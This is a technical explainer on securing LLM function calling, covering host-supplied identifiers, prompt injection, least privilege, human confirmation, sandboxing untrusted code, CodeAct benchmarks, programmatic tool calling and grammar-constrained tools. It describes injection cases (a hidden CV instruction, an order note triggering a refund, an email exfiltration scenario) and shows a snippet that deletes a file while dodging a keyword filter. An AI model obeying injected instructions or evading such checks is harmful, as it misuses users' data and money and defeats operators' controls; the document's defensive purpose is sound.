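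It is safer for the host to take the customer's ID from the login session, its own record of who has signed in, than to let the model fill in a `customer_id` argument. The model can take the number only from the text it is given, and a customer might mistype it or deliberately enter somebody else's. An integer field would accept 4818 even if the right number were 4817. The login session doesn't depend on anything in the conversation.

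OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, to reduce the model's work. For a customer's identity, this is also a security rule, because the model can't change an argument it doesn't supply.

The order number in a refund is different, because the customer may choose the order in conversation, and the model then has to pass the number on. The host should check the number rather than trust it. In its advice on identifiers for things like shopping baskets, the Model Context Protocol specification calls an identifier "a name, not a capability". Knowing a basket's name doesn't give anyone the right to open it, so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

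Limiting a query to the current customer is harder with `run_sql`, because the host would have to rewrite the model's SQL. It is better to let the database enforce the limit. OWASP suggests a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table but shows only part of the data. The account that runs the model's SQL could have access to a view of the current customer's orders but not to the full table. The host would have to set the current customer in a way that the model's SQL can't change.

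### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A model can also make a harmful call when its user is honest. Models often read text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as a web page, an email or a delivery company's note on an order. The host adds this text to the model's input, in the same token sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's question. If the text contains an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem called prompt injection.

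*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV, unseen by the recruiter, telling the model to approve it, and the model may approve the candidate as a result.

In the shop, a note on an order might likewise lead the model to request a refund that the customer never asked for. The function exists and the order number is an integer, so the call is schema-valid. The mask doesn't block it because the mask restricts only the form of a call, regardless of which part of the input prompted it.

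Prompt injection is named after SQL injection because in both, text meant as data acts as an instruction. But David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests prompt injection has an equally good fix. Parameter binding prevents SQL injection because a database processes queries and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no separate place for data. Developers can mark outside text as data, and training can teach a model to give it less weight, but both methods only reduce the risk. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

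A developer who lets a model query a database should assume that the model will sometimes make the wrong call, and limit what that call can do. David C recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's functions. The worst case is fairly mild for a function that reads one customer's orders, but with `run_sql` on an administrator's account, the attacker could steal or delete the entire database.

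OpenAI warned about this on the day it launched function calling. It cited a demonstration in which untrusted output from a tool made a model take unintended actions, and said that how to combine tools and models safely was an open research question. More than three years later, prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list of risks for applications that use language models, and excessive agency is third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

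### Least privilege and confirmation

The standard way to limit the damage is least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. OWASP describes a tool meant only to read data that connects to the database with an account that can also change and delete it. With a read-only account, a `DELETE` statement from `run_sql` would fail regardless of why the model wrote it. To protect privacy, the developer would also need to restrict which rows the account can read, since it could otherwise read every customer's orders.

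The functions can be narrower too. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email could get the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any one of three changes would prevent this: a plugin that can only read mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user has to press "send" on every message.

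Permissions can also change during a conversation. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A host could apply this by withdrawing `refund_order` once the model has read a note from outside the company. With OpenAI's models, the host could restrict which functions the model may call on the next turn. The rule is strict and would prevent some useful assistants, such as one that reads a supplier's invoice and then pays it.

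The usual safeguard for such cases is to have a person confirm the call. In 2023, OpenAI advised using information only from trusted tools and asking the user before any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) recommended that a person always be able to deny a call, and the July 2026 version still does. It also advises applications to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, because even a search query can carry private data out of the company.

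The specification recommends these points about users ("should") and requires servers to validate input, control access and limit the number of calls ("must"), but it can't enforce compliance. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide published by the US National Security Agency in May 2026, reported that many implementations had no authentication at all, and that others often didn't distinguish between permission to read data and permission to change it. Some had no way to require approval. Even where users had approved a server, it could often gain new abilities later without further approval.

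The host should write the confirmation message itself, using the arguments in the call and its own records: "Refund $84.00 for order 1207 to the card ending in 4410?" If the model writes the message, a hidden instruction that caused a bad refund could also make the model describe it reassuringly. The host should ask for confirmation only before actions that matter, because someone who has to approve every lookup will soon stop reading the messages.

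## Tools that take a program as their argument

The `run_sql` function passes a database one statement in a language made for databases. Other tools accept a whole program in a general-purpose language. OpenAI's guide to function calling has an example called `code_exec`, with a very short definition:

```json
{
  "type": "custom",
  "name": "code_exec",
  "description": "Executes arbitrary Python code."
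}
```

The definition has no schema because a custom tool takes plain text. OpenAI added this type of tool along with the GPT-5 model, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* explains. In the sample from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the user asks the model to print "hello world", and the model replies with a call like this:

```json
{
  "type": "custom_tool_call",
  "call_id": "call_7b20c4f1",
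  "name": "code_exec",
  "input": "print(\"hello world\")"
}
```

When a model calls a tool with a Python program as the argument, the program is only text until the host passes it to an interpreter. In an August 2025 example from Microsoft, a loop detects each call, runs the code locally and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's `bash` tool works the same way for shell commands, while its `code_execution` tool runs code on Anthropic's servers.

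These are all function calls like the weather lookup, but the format places almost no limit on what the model can request. A call to `get_weather` can only run the weather code that the developer wrote, whereas the model can use `code_exec` to request that the host read a file, train a statistical model or delete a folder. As with `run_sql`, strict mode wouldn't narrow the range of possible requests.

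### A call and a program compared

| | Ordinary function call | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | the listed functions | anything the executor's environment allows |
| Loops and branching | the model decides again after each result | the program decides as it runs |
| Intermediate data | goes into the model's input | can stay in the program's memory |
| Checks before running | the function name and every argument | the syntax, but not all behavior |
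| Limit on damage | the functions and the host's checks | mainly the sandbox |

An example in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* shows the second and third rows. A manager wants to know which of 20 employees have gone over their expense limits. With ordinary calls, thousands of expense items go into the model's input. A program can look up all 20 employees, add up their expenses and print only the names of those over the limit. Anthropic says this cuts what the model reads from hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines.

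Anthropic also counts 20 round trips for the ordinary method, which is too many for a model that can write several calls in one turn. It could request all 20 reports at once, as with the weather in Paris and Bogotá. A program would still save data and branch more quickly. If a report is missing, a program can try another source immediately, while ordinary calls need another round trip.

A model can't detect anything odd in data it doesn't receive. If one employee's expenses are in yen, the program may add them up as dollars and report enormous overspending. But withholding the data also improves security, because an instruction hidden in an expense note can't influence the model if the program prints only names.

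### Why no checker can approve every program

A host can check a refund call before running it because the developer wrote the refund function and the call supplies only an order number. To check a call whose argument is a program, the host would have to work out what the code will do, which no procedure can do for every program.

Suppose somebody has written a checker called `deletes_files`. It takes any program and always answers correctly whether running that program would delete files. Here is a program that includes the checker and applies it to itself:

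```python
def trick():
    if deletes_files(trick):
        return
    delete_everything()
```

If the checker answers yes, `trick` returns immediately and deletes nothing. If it answers no, `trick` deletes everything. Either answer is wrong, so no checker can always be right.

The same construction works for sending data, spending money, or any other behavior that some programs have and others don't. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version, now called Rice's theorem, about the results that programs compute.

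Checking programs is still useful despite the theorem, because a checker can classify many of them correctly and return "unsure" for the rest. A host could then run only the programs the checker has proved harmless, though it would also reject many harmless programs that the checker couldn't classify.

Searching the code for dangerous words is much weaker. A host might block any program that contains `os.remove`, Python's command for deleting a file. This line deletes a file without containing that phrase:

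```python
getattr(os, "re" + "move")("orders.db")
```

A sandbox limits what a program can do, so nobody has to predict what it will do. If the program has only a copy of the files, deleting them does no lasting harm. If it has no network connection, it can't send data anywhere. A time limit stops a program that would otherwise run forever. The sandbox has to set these limits because arbitrary code, unlike an ordinary call, isn't restricted to a short list of functions.

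A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so if a developer copies a customer table into the sandbox and leaves the network open, a program running there can send the whole table to a stranger.

Anthropic describes three places to run a model's code. The developer's application can run it directly. This takes the least work, but untrusted code then runs outside a sandbox. The developer can build a sandbox, which is safer but hard to maintain. Anthropic can also run the code in its own containers. It keeps data from those containers for up to 30 days, so this option isn't available under a zero data retention agreement.

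### Narrow functions that can do a lot

Giving a model a short list of functions can be riskier than letting it run a program. OpenAI's `submit_refund()` takes no arguments, so there is only one valid way to call it, but that call moves money. A Python program in an offline sandbox can take endless forms, yet it may be able to do nothing worse than waste processor time.

Functions can also combine into something broader. Suppose a coding assistant has two functions:

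| Function | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `write_file` | a path and some text | saves the text |
| `run_tests` | none | runs the project's test files |

A model that can write files and call `run_tests` can run arbitrary Python, because a test file is a program. Neither function looks like a way to do this, and both calls would pass a schema check. The model could also run code without `run_tests` if it can edit a script that the computer runs every night. A developer who doesn't want a model to run code therefore has to consider its functions together, along with anything else that may later run the files it writes.

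The code behind a function matters as much as its schema. A calculator tool in an Anthropic tutorial takes an arithmetic expression as a string. The sample code removes every character except digits, parentheses, the decimal point and the four basic operators, then passes what remains to `eval`, which runs a string as Python. Anthropic warns that this is bad practice and uses it only for demonstration.

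The filter removes letters, so the model can't name a file or a Python command. It still lets through `9**9**9`, where `**` means "to the power of". The result has about 370 million digits, and computing it could occupy the host for a long time. The filter can also change the calculation without raising an error, turning `2^3` into `23` and `10% of 50` into `1050`.

### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting models act by writing programs. In the CodeAct method, the model writes Python, an interpreter runs it, and the output or error message goes back to the model. The researchers compared CodeAct with JSON calls and calls in a fixed text format, using 17 models.

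One experiment required only a single call per task, so loops and variables couldn't help. For most models, code did about as well as the other formats or better. Llama 2 13B got 38.1% right with code and only 8.5% with JSON. But gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, got 82.7% right with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspected that the companies behind closed models had trained them to write JSON calls.

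The other experiment used 82 new tasks that usually needed several calls to several tools. They covered web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. The model had at most 10 turns to submit the exact answer. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Code | JSON | Text | Average turns, code / JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 / 7.6 |
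| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 / 8.3 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 / 8.6 |

The same GPT-4 model that had done better with JSON on single calls now did much better with code. This supports the explanation that loops and variables help, since a program can apply the same steps to a whole list in one turn. The turn limit probably helped code too, because a format that needs more turns is more likely to reach the limit.

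Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. This count overstates code's advantage because one of the tied models, Llama 2 13B, scored zero in all three formats, and the best open model reached only 15.9% in any format. The strong evidence comes from the closed models that could do a fair share of the tasks.

Code also gave the models access to software that nobody had set up as a tool. In one demonstration, a small model trained by Wang and colleagues used standard Python packages to download a table, fit a regression model and plot the results. When the code failed, the model used Python's error messages to fix it.

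### A program that calls declared functions

CodeAct already let programs call functions that the developer had written, and companies later built products around this idea. In the fall of 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced Code Mode, which turns Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools into functions that a model's TypeScript code can call. Anthropic described a similar design that November in an article on code execution with MCP. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer programmatic tool calling, in which the provider runs the model's program and the developer's application still runs the functions.

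Anthropic's sample program uses raw SQL to add up sales for five regions. The version below uses a typed function, `get_sales`, instead. Its schema requires one of the five regions and a whole number for the month.

```python
regions = ["West", "East", "Central", "North", "South"]
totals = {}
for region in regions:
    rows = json.loads(await get_sales({"region": region, "month": 9}))
    totals[region] = sum(row["revenue"] for row in rows)
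top = max(totals, key=totals.get)
print(top, totals[top])
```

Claude writes the whole program in one go, and Anthropic's container starts running it. When the code reaches `get_sales` for the first time, it pauses, and the host receives this call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01W7",
  "name": "get_sales",
  "input": { "region": "West", "month": 9 },
  "caller": {
    "type": "code_execution_20260120",
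    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_01P4"
  }
}
```

This call looks like any other except for its `caller` field, which links it to the program. The host looks up the sales and returns the rows with the container's identifier. The program then adds up the revenue for the West and moves on to the East. After five pauses it prints one line, such as `East 412000`, and only that line goes into Claude's input. Claude has generated text twice, once for the program and once for the answer.

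The model has to write the right field name, `revenue`, into the program before the tool returns any rows. If the field is named `total` instead, the code fails. In a direct call, the model can read whatever the tool returns, so a missing description of the result matters less. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* adds an `output_schema` to function definitions to describe the result, while Anthropic tells developers to describe the output format in detail.

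If the host returns no result for about four minutes, Anthropic's container raises an error inside the program, and Claude typically tries the call again. Repeating a sales lookup is harmless, but if the function issues refunds and the first call was only slow, the customer may get the money twice. OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where possible, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. A refund function could do this by checking whether the shop has already refunded the order.

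OpenAI's version uses JavaScript and runs each program in a fresh, isolated environment. The program has no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. It can affect the outside world only through the tools the developer has enabled, so the developer's list of functions again limits what can happen. But if the developer enables a shell tool, a program can use it to do whatever that shell's environment allows.

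### Arguments that no mask has covered

In a direct call, the model writes `"month": 9` token by token, and strict mode can block an opening quotation mark before the 9. Now suppose that the sales program takes the month from a date:

```python
month = "2026-09".split("-")[1]
rows = json.loads(await get_sales({"region": "West", "month": month}))
```

In the call, the model has written only the variable name `month`, whose value is the string `"09"`, but the schema requires a whole number. The error appears only when the code runs, after sampling has finished. A mask could in principle check a number that the model writes directly into the call, but it can't check every computed value, because no checker can predict every program's behavior.

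Anthropic doesn't support tools with `strict: true` in programmatic calls, so developers have to turn off strict mode on any tool that Claude's programs may call. This is probably because strict mode, as Anthropic describes it, limits the tokens that Claude can sample, and a running program computes its arguments without sampling any.

OpenAI's guide to programmatic calling doesn't mention strict mode. Whether or not strict mode is on, constrained decoding can't enforce a schema on a value that a JavaScript program computes when it runs. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call in their own application, including calls from programs that OpenAI hosts.

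The host can check every call with an ordinary JSON Schema validator. For the month above, the validator would return the error that `month` must be a whole number. Anthropic passes such errors to the running program, which can handle them or stop and let Claude fix the code.

The other checks from the refund example also apply to every call. When a program makes calls in a loop, the host should limit the total refunded as well. A program that goes through 200 orders could request an $84 refund for each. Every request might be within the shop's limit per refund, but together they would cost $16,800.

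OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, developers can use the `allowed_callers` field to set which kinds of call are allowed for each tool. Anthropic says that Claude "is guided" to follow this setting, which is weaker than a guarantee. To restrict refunds to direct calls, a host can check the `caller` field of each refund call and reject any that aren't direct.

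### When programs save money

Anthropic has published comparisons of Claude with and without programmatic calling:

| Task | Input tokens or cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better |
| Project management with 75 tools | about 38% fewer billed input tokens | no change in accuracy |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | about 8% higher cost | no change in scores |

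Programs suit web research because they can filter long search results before Claude reads them. In the customer service test, which covers airlines, shops and telecoms, each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, so a program has little to combine. Claude still has to write the code, and Anthropic still has to start a container.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, although it included one in which the product raised costs. In the August 2026 comparison on BFCL, two GPT-5.6 models each gained 10.6 points in accuracy by writing calls as programs. Anthropic's two tests of agents with business tools showed no gain in accuracy. GPT-4's 20-point advantage from CodeAct in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would gain. Current models can write several JSON calls in one turn, and their makers have trained them heavily on tool use.

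OpenAI recommends starting with direct calls and comparing both methods on typical tasks, including their effects on safety and approvals. Direct calls are better when the model must judge each result before deciding what to do next, because a program can't make that judgment in advance.

### Grammars written by the developer

A developer can offer the model a small language that is more expressive than typed fields but more restricted than arbitrary code. With OpenAI's custom tools, the developer defines the language's grammar with a regular expression or in the notation of Lark, a Python parsing library, and LLGuidance enforces that grammar.

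OpenAI's example is a tool called `math_exp`, with a grammar for simple arithmetic. A shorter grammar that permits the same texts looks like this:

```
start: sum
sum: product (" + " product)*
product: factor (" * " factor)*
factor: /[0-9]+/
```

A sum is one or more products separated by plus signs. A product is one or more whole numbers separated by multiplication signs. Each sign must have a space on either side, and the pattern in the last line matches one or more digits.

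When the user asks for four plus four, the model writes `4 + 4`. For `4 + 4 * 2`, the grammar treats `4` as one product and `4 * 2` as another, so a calculator that follows this structure multiplies first and gets 12. Here is how the mask changes as the model writes:

| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | a digit |
| `4` | another digit, a space or the end |
| `4` and a space | `+` or `*` |
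| `4 +` | a space |
| `4 +` and a space | a digit |

The grammar forbids `4+4` because the spaces are missing, and it also forbids `4 - 4`, `4.5` and `(4 + 4) * 2`. No rule refers to itself, so a regular expression could describe the same texts. To allow parentheses, the developer could change the last line to `factor: /[0-9]+/ | "(" sum ")"`, which would let expressions contain other expressions to any depth.

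This arithmetic language is small enough that a host can know what any expression in it will do. It has no loops, no way to name a file, and no exponentiation, so `9**9**9` is impossible and the result never has more digits than the expression has characters. The developer still has to evaluate the expression with a program that only does arithmetic.

The answer can still be wrong. The grammar has no minus sign, so if the user asks for 10 minus 3, the model may write `10 + 3`. OpenAI's example regular expression for a tool that saves a timestamp has similar gaps. It accepts `August 7th 2025 at 10AM`, but also `February 31st 2025 at 10AM`. It has no place for minutes, so the model can't write 10:30.

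A developer can add a loop without giving up much control. This grammar allows a loop over two cities and nothing else:

```
start: "for city in [" CITY (", " CITY)* "]: get_weather(city)"
CITY: "'Paris'" | "'Bogotá'"
```

Every permitted program ends because it loops over a finite list of cities. Each argument to `get_weather` comes from that list, which the mask has checked, so here the grammar does cover the calls inside the loop. Programs in this language can't read a date, add two numbers or react to a result. Adding any of these features would make the language more useful but its programs harder to check.

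Larger grammars are also harder to get right. Lark first splits the text into pieces, taking the longest match it can, and then applies the rules that combine them. If a grammar requires free text followed by the word `refund`, the free-text piece may include `refund` too. OpenAI recommends using one pattern to describe both the free text and the word that follows. It also warns that a difficult grammar can cause the model to produce long, repetitive output that follows the rules but makes no sense.

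A grammar for all of Python would guarantee that the interpreter could parse the model's code. It would permit this program, which prints a report:

```python
print(open("report.txt").read())
```

It would also permit this one, which deletes a folder and everything in it:

```python
import shutil
shutil.rmtree("/data")
```

Both are syntactically valid Python, as is `prnt("hello")`, which fails when it runs because no function has that name. Enforcing a full Python grammar would avoid some retries caused by missing brackets, but the host would still need the same sandbox.
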